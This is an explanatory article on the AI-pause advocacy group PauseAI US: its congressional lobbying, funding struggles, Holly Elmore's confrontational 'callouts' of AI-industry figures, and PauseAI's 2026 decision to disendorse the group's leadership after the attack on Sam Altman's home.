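The organisers taught volunteers to be nonviolent, follow the law scrupulously and say plainly what they feared. They told everyone to lead by asking each congressional office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development, which in practice means a deal between the United States and China, and by asking each member of Congress to speak publicly about the risk of extinction.

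Volunteers had a more moderate option, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, for offices that wouldn't go that far. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. The bill had stalled in the Senate commerce committee, so volunteers asked senators on that committee to push for a vote. They also made extra requests to members of the foreign affairs and commerce committees, mostly to hold hearings.

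The case for a treaty was largely the one De Simone had made to congressional staff in 2024, based on Cold War precedents and control of the chip supply. Volunteers could add that China has said publicly that it doesn't want to lose control of AI either, and cite polls and public statements as signs of wide support for a ban.

Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, advised them to say "multilateral agreement" because the Senate has to ratify a treaty. He said a notoriously rude staffer had asked him whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy agreed that it would be foolish for the United States to pause alone and said the two countries should negotiate as they had in the Cold War. This apparently made the staffer stop and think.

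De Simone wrote that dozens of people met with their representatives' offices. One attendee's account suggests that De Simone booked meetings for at least 60 people. Neither gives the total number of meetings. The attendee was not a neutral observer, because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. But after reading arguments online, they had expected to disagree with PauseAI US more than they did. The lobbying workshop was entirely about polite, professional conversation with policymakers.

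The attendee was impressed and hopeful, but found the meetings hard to judge because staffers' job is to be friendly and make visitors feel heard. Two staffers came to one meeting, and others asked good questions, including when superhuman AI might arrive. Nobody was free at Senator Cory Booker's office, so the volunteers left with contact details. Representative Veronica Escobar had agreed to meet in person but was delayed by a vote and had time only to say hello. All the attendee's own representatives were Democrats, who had little influence over Republican-controlled committees. The most concrete result was that two volunteers from New Jersey got a possible introduction to at least two more offices.

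This is roughly what a first visit to Congress usually produces, and the organisers told volunteers to treat the meetings as a beginning. Their value therefore depends on how many people followed up, and finding that out would take months.

The Capitol protest took place in the middle of the meetings. The organisers had a police permit for the West Front Lawn from four to six o'clock, according to PauseAI DC's *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*. In his speech, De Simone compared the AI companies to a space agency putting people on unsteerable rockets with a one-in-five chance of exploding. He also reminded the crowd that Washington and Moscow had agreed to ban above-ground nuclear tests and, later, a whole class of missiles. The attendee, who had never been to a protest before, saw little interest from anyone outside it, perhaps because Washington has so many protests. The attendee thought the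 main effect was on the protesters, who came to feel that they belonged to a movement.

### Money

In November 2024, before any of this expansion, the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Elmore had been counting on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds much AI safety work with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund had given her several smaller grants, but she got nothing in its main round. PauseAI US asked the public for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025. It expected to spend $260,000 a year on salaries for its three staff, about $24,000 on running costs and up to $15,000 on events.

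One potential donor asked whether the fund's refusal was a reason for others to refuse too. Elmore said she hadn't yet had any feedback and would share what she could. A commenter raised Tallinn's investments in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Elmore thought the people who choose the fund's grants might be more biased towards the industry than they realised. Another commenter disputed her account of why Tallinn leaves the choice to others. Someone else asked whether Donald Trump's return to office would make a pause harder to win support for. She replied that this was a reason to stay and that the group's next steps would be the same whoever was president.

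When asked what would happen if the appeal failed, she said that PauseAI US could, at its smallest, consist of her alone, earning enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. She had already gone without some of her pay and donated a considerable part of the rest.

The appeal brought in $100,000, or about four months' spending. According to the donation record on Manifund, $90,000 of that came from Greg Colbourn, who donated a bitcoin. He thought that only a global moratorium would let people survive the next five to ten years. The other 11 gifts totalled $10,000, including one of $5,000.

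PauseAI US ended 2024 with a surplus of $39,224, according to Siviq, which summarises nonprofits' tax filings. If Colbourn's gift counted as income for that year, the group would have run a deficit of about $50,000 without it.

PauseAI US had few other sources of funding. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, would not support the group "for political reasons". She wrote the post for a vote among Effective Altruism Forum users on how to divide a donation fund. One donor to the appeal gave more after seeing PauseAI US ahead of every other existential risk group in the vote, although it was not yet high enough to win a prize.

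PauseAI US also struggled to raise small sums. In 2025 it asked for $10,000 to license two years of Muster, software that lets supporters call their representatives from a web page and records each call automatically. Until then, volunteers had to talk callers through several steps and ask them to fill in a form afterwards. Nine supporters had given $6,375 by December 2025, and the total had not changed by October 2026. The group seems to have licensed the software anyway, since a November 2025 call to action against preemption linked to it.

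The budget still grew. At the end of 2025, Elmore put it at $440,000 a year, about 50% more than the group had planned to spend a year earlier. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute published details of a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US for raising public awareness and building community engagement. The grant would pay for more than five months at the new rate, but it is only a fifth of the $1 million Elmore had hoped to raise for 2026. It also makes her description of a group with "no big funders" out of date.

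PauseAI US no longer works with Manifund, the funding platform that kept it going through 2024. The group says on its Manifund profile that it left because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

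## How did the strategy change, and why did PauseAI break with the group?

Elmore started PauseAI US expecting to spend much of her time protesting against AI companies. By about June 2026, protest had become a smaller part of the work. She had just moved from San Francisco to Washington, and she told Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that the group now concentrated on contact with elected officials. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, is a member of PauseAI US and had joined some of its early protests.

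Elmore didn't think the protests had failed. She said they had made the news despite being small, but other groups were now holding their own, and she was ready to focus on government.

### How much really changed

PauseAI US turned towards Congress gradually. De Simone was already lobbying in August 2024, when the group still called protests the core of its volunteer organising. In April 2025, De Simone described local organising as "the heart and soul of our movement" and said that pressure on lawmakers would be pivotal. A month later, the moratorium on state AI laws gave volunteers an urgent reason to call lawmakers.

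The newsletter fits this pattern. Of the four issues Reletter lists, two open with preemption and one with applications for PauseCon. None opens with the moral failings of people who work at AI companies, although Elmore was denouncing some of those people on social media by the time the last two issues came out.

The group's central demand didn't change. The Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for a six-month pause, but Elmore told a reader of her personal Substack that PauseAI had wanted an indefinite one "from the beginning".

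### Giving up on effective altruists

Elmore's view of whom she could persuade changed more. When she first became convinced that AI was dangerous, she asked people in effective altruism and the related rationalist community why they didn't talk to the public about it. By her account, they answered that the subject was too weird and would make the community look bad. She later proposed a pause to Open Philanthropy as a new cause area, an approach she had learned at Rethink Priorities. She told Shapira that the objections made no sense to her.

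She kept trying through 2024, when she answered long lists of questions from Effective Altruism Forum users during the donation election. A year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that this had paid off financially, though perhaps no better than other uses of her time. She had also hoped it would help effective altruists understand PauseAI, but she no longer thought it was worth her "time or energy to try to convince you". She predicted that the movement would eventually split into a camp that supported the AI industry and one that opposed it.

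Elmore gave a more specific reason for leaving in her interview with Shapira. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out in September 2025, and PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities. Users of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, seemed to her more excited by critiques of the book than by the book itself. She called this the betrayal that led her to leave. But she was already bitter by June 2025, when she compared herself in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* to "a spurned lover who can't believe the love wasn't real". The book's reception probably confirmed a decision she had half made.

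She could be very sharp with former allies. She told one forum user who had objected to her approach, "PauseAI doesn't need you." Another user replied that the first user had made big sacrifices to work on AI and had worked with De Simone on a project about grassroots campaigning. If so, she was pushing away someone who already took her work seriously.

### The case for confrontation

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Elmore commented "Sellout" on X, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her published that December. She told Shapira that this began her "call-out phase". Carlsmith had published a long essay on the reasons against taking the job but took it anyway, and Elmore couldn't stand how people congratulated him.

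She then criticised other well-known people, including some who also fear that AI will kill everyone. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter reviews new models in detail and also warns about extinction. Elmore thinks his obvious enjoyment of the models teaches readers that they can worry about AI without doing anything about it. Yudkowsky disliked the callouts too. By Elmore's account, he told her he was afraid of what she would do if she had power in his movement, and the conversation more or less ended their relationship.

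Condemning people by name had some precedent in the pause movement. In November 2024, a critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* complained about protest chants that called Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic reckless. Someone replied that this was tame for a protest. Both men run companies, though, while Elmore's later targets included employees and commentators.

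One LessWrong user summarised her essay on callouts as arguing that the situation is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that callouts bring in donors and recruits.

Elmore explained the middle part of this argument to Shapira. If she politely asks an Anthropic employee whether they have considered the danger, she expects them to say they have been thinking about AI safety for ten years and then give the company's reasons for building AI. She thinks an insult might get past the rehearsed answer, and that good people will care more about the consequences of their work than about having been insulted. She calls the habit of giving people the benefit of the doubt about their motives "toxic charity" and says the AI industry depends on it.

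Shapira agreed that joining an AI company deserves moral criticism, but he objected to Elmore guessing in public at what people privately feel. He said some of her guesses would be right, but others would be wrong, and people upset by them would miss her good points. Elmore answered that she was willing to speculate more than the rules of debate allow. She also admitted that she often speaks with more anger than necessary and hadn't calculated everything for effect.

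There isn't much evidence that the callouts work. Elmore takes hurt feelings as a sign that a criticism contained some truth, but false accusations also hurt people. Reletter puts the number of paid subscribers to Elmore's personal Substack only in the tens, though supporters may donate to PauseAI US in other ways.

It is also unclear whether Elmore makes the callouts on behalf of PauseAI US or only for herself. Around June 2026 she wrote on her Substack that she had always seen them as "pretty extracurricular" to the group's main work of connecting constituents with their representatives. Yet the same Substack lists paid subscriptions as tax-deductible donations to PauseAI US. A LessWrong user also said Elmore had elsewhere presented the attacks as the organisation's view, on the principle that "the founder is the startup". A newcomer to her posts could reasonably think she spoke for the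 group.

### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack of 10 April 2026 forced both organisations to explain themselves. The suspect had used PauseAI's public Discord server, which PauseAI US does not run. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. After the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as moderators routinely do after a ban, but stopped when staff realised investigators might need them.

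PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely because they give frightened people something constructive to do. That is plausible, but this case doesn't fit the argument well, since the man involved had already found such a movement and posted in it for two years.

Elmore mostly distinguished between the two organisations in her answer. She told Shapira that PauseAI US was strict about who could join its server. She said the suspect might have tried to join and been turned away because of his username, but she didn't know. She defended PauseAI's moderators, who she thought had done everything right.

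Elmore was much angrier with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of both PauseAI and Stop AI, who had blamed the movement's rhetoric for the attack. She said she had received some frightening comments herself. If talk of AI's dangers could inspire someone to attack Altman, she argued, then calling her a violent revolutionary could inspire someone to attack her. This is a fair reply to Weiss-Blatt, but it also counts against Elmore's callouts, because by the same reasoning her public accusations could put their targets in danger.

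The two groups then drew different lessons from the attack. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* presented courtesy and good faith as the way to win a pause. Elmore continued the callouts. On her Substack she introduced "Holly's basilisk", a thought experiment about what happens to AI developers if the world narrowly avoids a disaster. She argued that people will want justice, and that having broken no law might not protect the developers, because that defence failed at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders.

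Shapira pressed her on whether she would really jail people for working at Anthropic in 2026. She said that she wasn't proposing a particular law and didn't want executions or vigilante justice. She thought prison would be a fair punishment for people who knowingly put everyone at risk, but that it might be wiser to let them off in exchange for help with safety. She had written the piece mainly to make employees imagine such a trial and leave.

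### PauseAI cuts its ties

PauseAI had long tried to convince readers that the two groups were separate, without much success. When da Rui and Fournes repeated this in their 2026 appeal for funds, a commenter replied that whatever one group did would still affect how the public saw the other.

PauseAI broke with PauseAI US around the beginning of September 2026, when Fournes announced in an email to supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". This applied to Elmore and her colleagues, and Fournes invited volunteers in the United States to keep working with PauseAI. The date comes from the LessWrong discussion of the email, in which one user used 4 September as a cutoff, presumably because they were writing that day.

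Fournes's main reason was PauseAI's "fundamental commitment to nonviolence". He wrote that PauseAI criticises harmful actions, but that attacking people's character conflicts with this commitment, both in itself and in what it leads to. He also argued on practical grounds that PauseAI would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". He thought the AI safety community was starting to support a pause, and PauseAI wanted to make that easy for people who had disagreed with it.

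The email contained hardly any of Elmore's own words, so one LessWrong user posted a statement of hers. In it, she said it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in "disempowering or destroying humanity". She wrote that people reject this critique because they are doing wrong, so "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique."

Both groups want a treaty and think politicians need pressure from voters, so the break was not about what to ask for. They differed somewhat over how much a government could do without that pressure, but two allied organisations could easily tolerate that disagreement. When the White House restricted Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, Elmore welcomed it as proof that a government could stop an AI company if it wanted to. Fournes was more cautious and argued that whatever one executive does overnight without public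 backing, another can undo.

Money may have played a part. One LessWrong user said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked funding for all advocacy, and for anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined very broadly. The user thought this had probably helped to make PauseAI nervous about its image, and said that PauseAI US was a large part of why the funders were angry. PauseAI was short of money. Fournes had told readers of the funding appeal that a new donation would keep the organisation going for two more months, and that it would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. He also stressed that a good reputation was important. This does not prove that a funder asked for the break, and a group could reasonably want to protect its reputation anyway.

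### Was the separation necessary?

Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position, he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name to do it. He added that he wasn't endorsing every reason PauseAI had given.

Some of the best evidence for his view came from people who had been put off by Elmore's reputation. One had hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch because they assumed that PauseAI approved of her approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what the American group did. A third, who works on AI safety, said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery for attending a conference that many other LessWrong users attended. Her original complaint was about a tweet that he called a joke. A reader who looked up the tweet said they would have taken it seriously too, but the slavery comparison was in addition to that complaint.

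Other testimony was weaker. One commenter claimed that Elmore had sworn never to work with Shapira again after they organised a protest together, but added that, according to Shapira, the two had since reconciled. Another withdrew an accusation after realising it was about someone else's actions. The discussion is good evidence that Elmore had a bad reputation among LessWrong users. It says little about how most Americans see the group, since hardly any of the voters PauseAI US is trying to reach will have read her posts about Joe Carlsmith.

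### Judging people's character

Many who disliked Elmore's conduct still rejected PauseAI's principle. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called it absurd to treat attacks on character as violence, since people need to judge one another's character to cooperate ethically. Another user thought the problem was that Elmore was sometimes wrong about people. Likewise, if a campaigner exaggerates the risks of AI, the remedy is accuracy, and nobody would call the exaggeration a breach of nonviolence.

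PauseAI's defenders made more practical arguments. One pointed out that marriage counsellors find a couple much harder to help once one spouse says the other has a bad character, even though complaints about behaviour may imply the same thing. Another suggested that organisations should stick to facts anyone can check, such as a company abandoning a safety commitment, and leave judging people to individuals. That seems the best rule proposed. Elmore could still share her opinions, though she would have to make it much clearer when she was speaking for herself. The rule also doesn't depend on PauseAI's weakest claim, that harsh words about someone's character are incompatible with nonviolence.

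### Does a radical flank help?

In the discussion, Shapira defended Elmore with the radical flank argument, which holds that an extreme group makes moderate ones seem reasonable. He has disagreed with her publicly, but he said that when she goes further than anyone else, she makes it easier for him to speak bluntly too. In his experience, people rarely allow themselves a thought until they have seen someone else express it.

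He admitted that this was personal observation. A sceptic replied that harsh moral condemnation didn't seem to have worked well in animal advocacy, where Elmore has much more experience. The sceptic added that her case for callouts doesn't explain how they move the Overton window. The sceptic was also relying on an impression, so neither side had much evidence.

Elmore seems to have become less sure that she can embolden others. In about August 2026 she published an essay titled "You can't have courage for someone else", and she described that as the most painful lesson of running PauseAI US. She used to think that many people lacked courage and that she could give it to them "by just taking the hits myself". Shapira may be an exception, since he was already willing to argue in public.

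Even if radical flanks do help moderate groups, that favours the separation, because a moderate group benefits only if people can tell it from the radical one, and few newcomers could tell PauseAI from PauseAI US. One user proposed that funders persuade Elmore to give the name to PauseAI and start a more combative organisation of her own, so that the two could play "good cop, bad cop". Others wanted PauseAI to change its name, though one worried that this would reward PauseAI US for behaving badly.

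### Safety researchers and the threat of trials

The talk of Nuremberg worried people who hoped for help from inside the companies. One user argued that a safety researcher at an AI company might write a paper that campaigners could show to politicians, but probably wouldn't if the campaigners planned to put the researcher on trial. Another cited military strategists, such as Sun Tzu and Thomas Schelling, who advise leaving an opponent a way to retreat. A third recalled that physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons later helped win arms control agreements.

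PauseAI already depends on technical researchers to some extent. In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, one of its campaigners told a researcher that its meetings with politicians "could not work" without technical research to point to. Elmore sees less value in such research. In a tweet about Ben Goldhaber, who had moved from a safety laboratory to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), she wrote that its findings were much more likely to help make models more capable.

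Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the idea of trials. He argued that calling for a criminal trial can't be a call for violence, because trials are how a society avoids private violence, and that most people would expect someone to be prosecuted for building a machine that might kill everyone. But he wanted courts to apply existing law, such as the law on reckless endangerment, and opposed new crimes created after the fact. Elmore had told Shapira that her version would need a new kind of international trial and a new crime against humanity. Habryka was therefore defending a milder proposal than hers, and a researcher deciding whether to help PauseAI US would have good reason to worry about her version.
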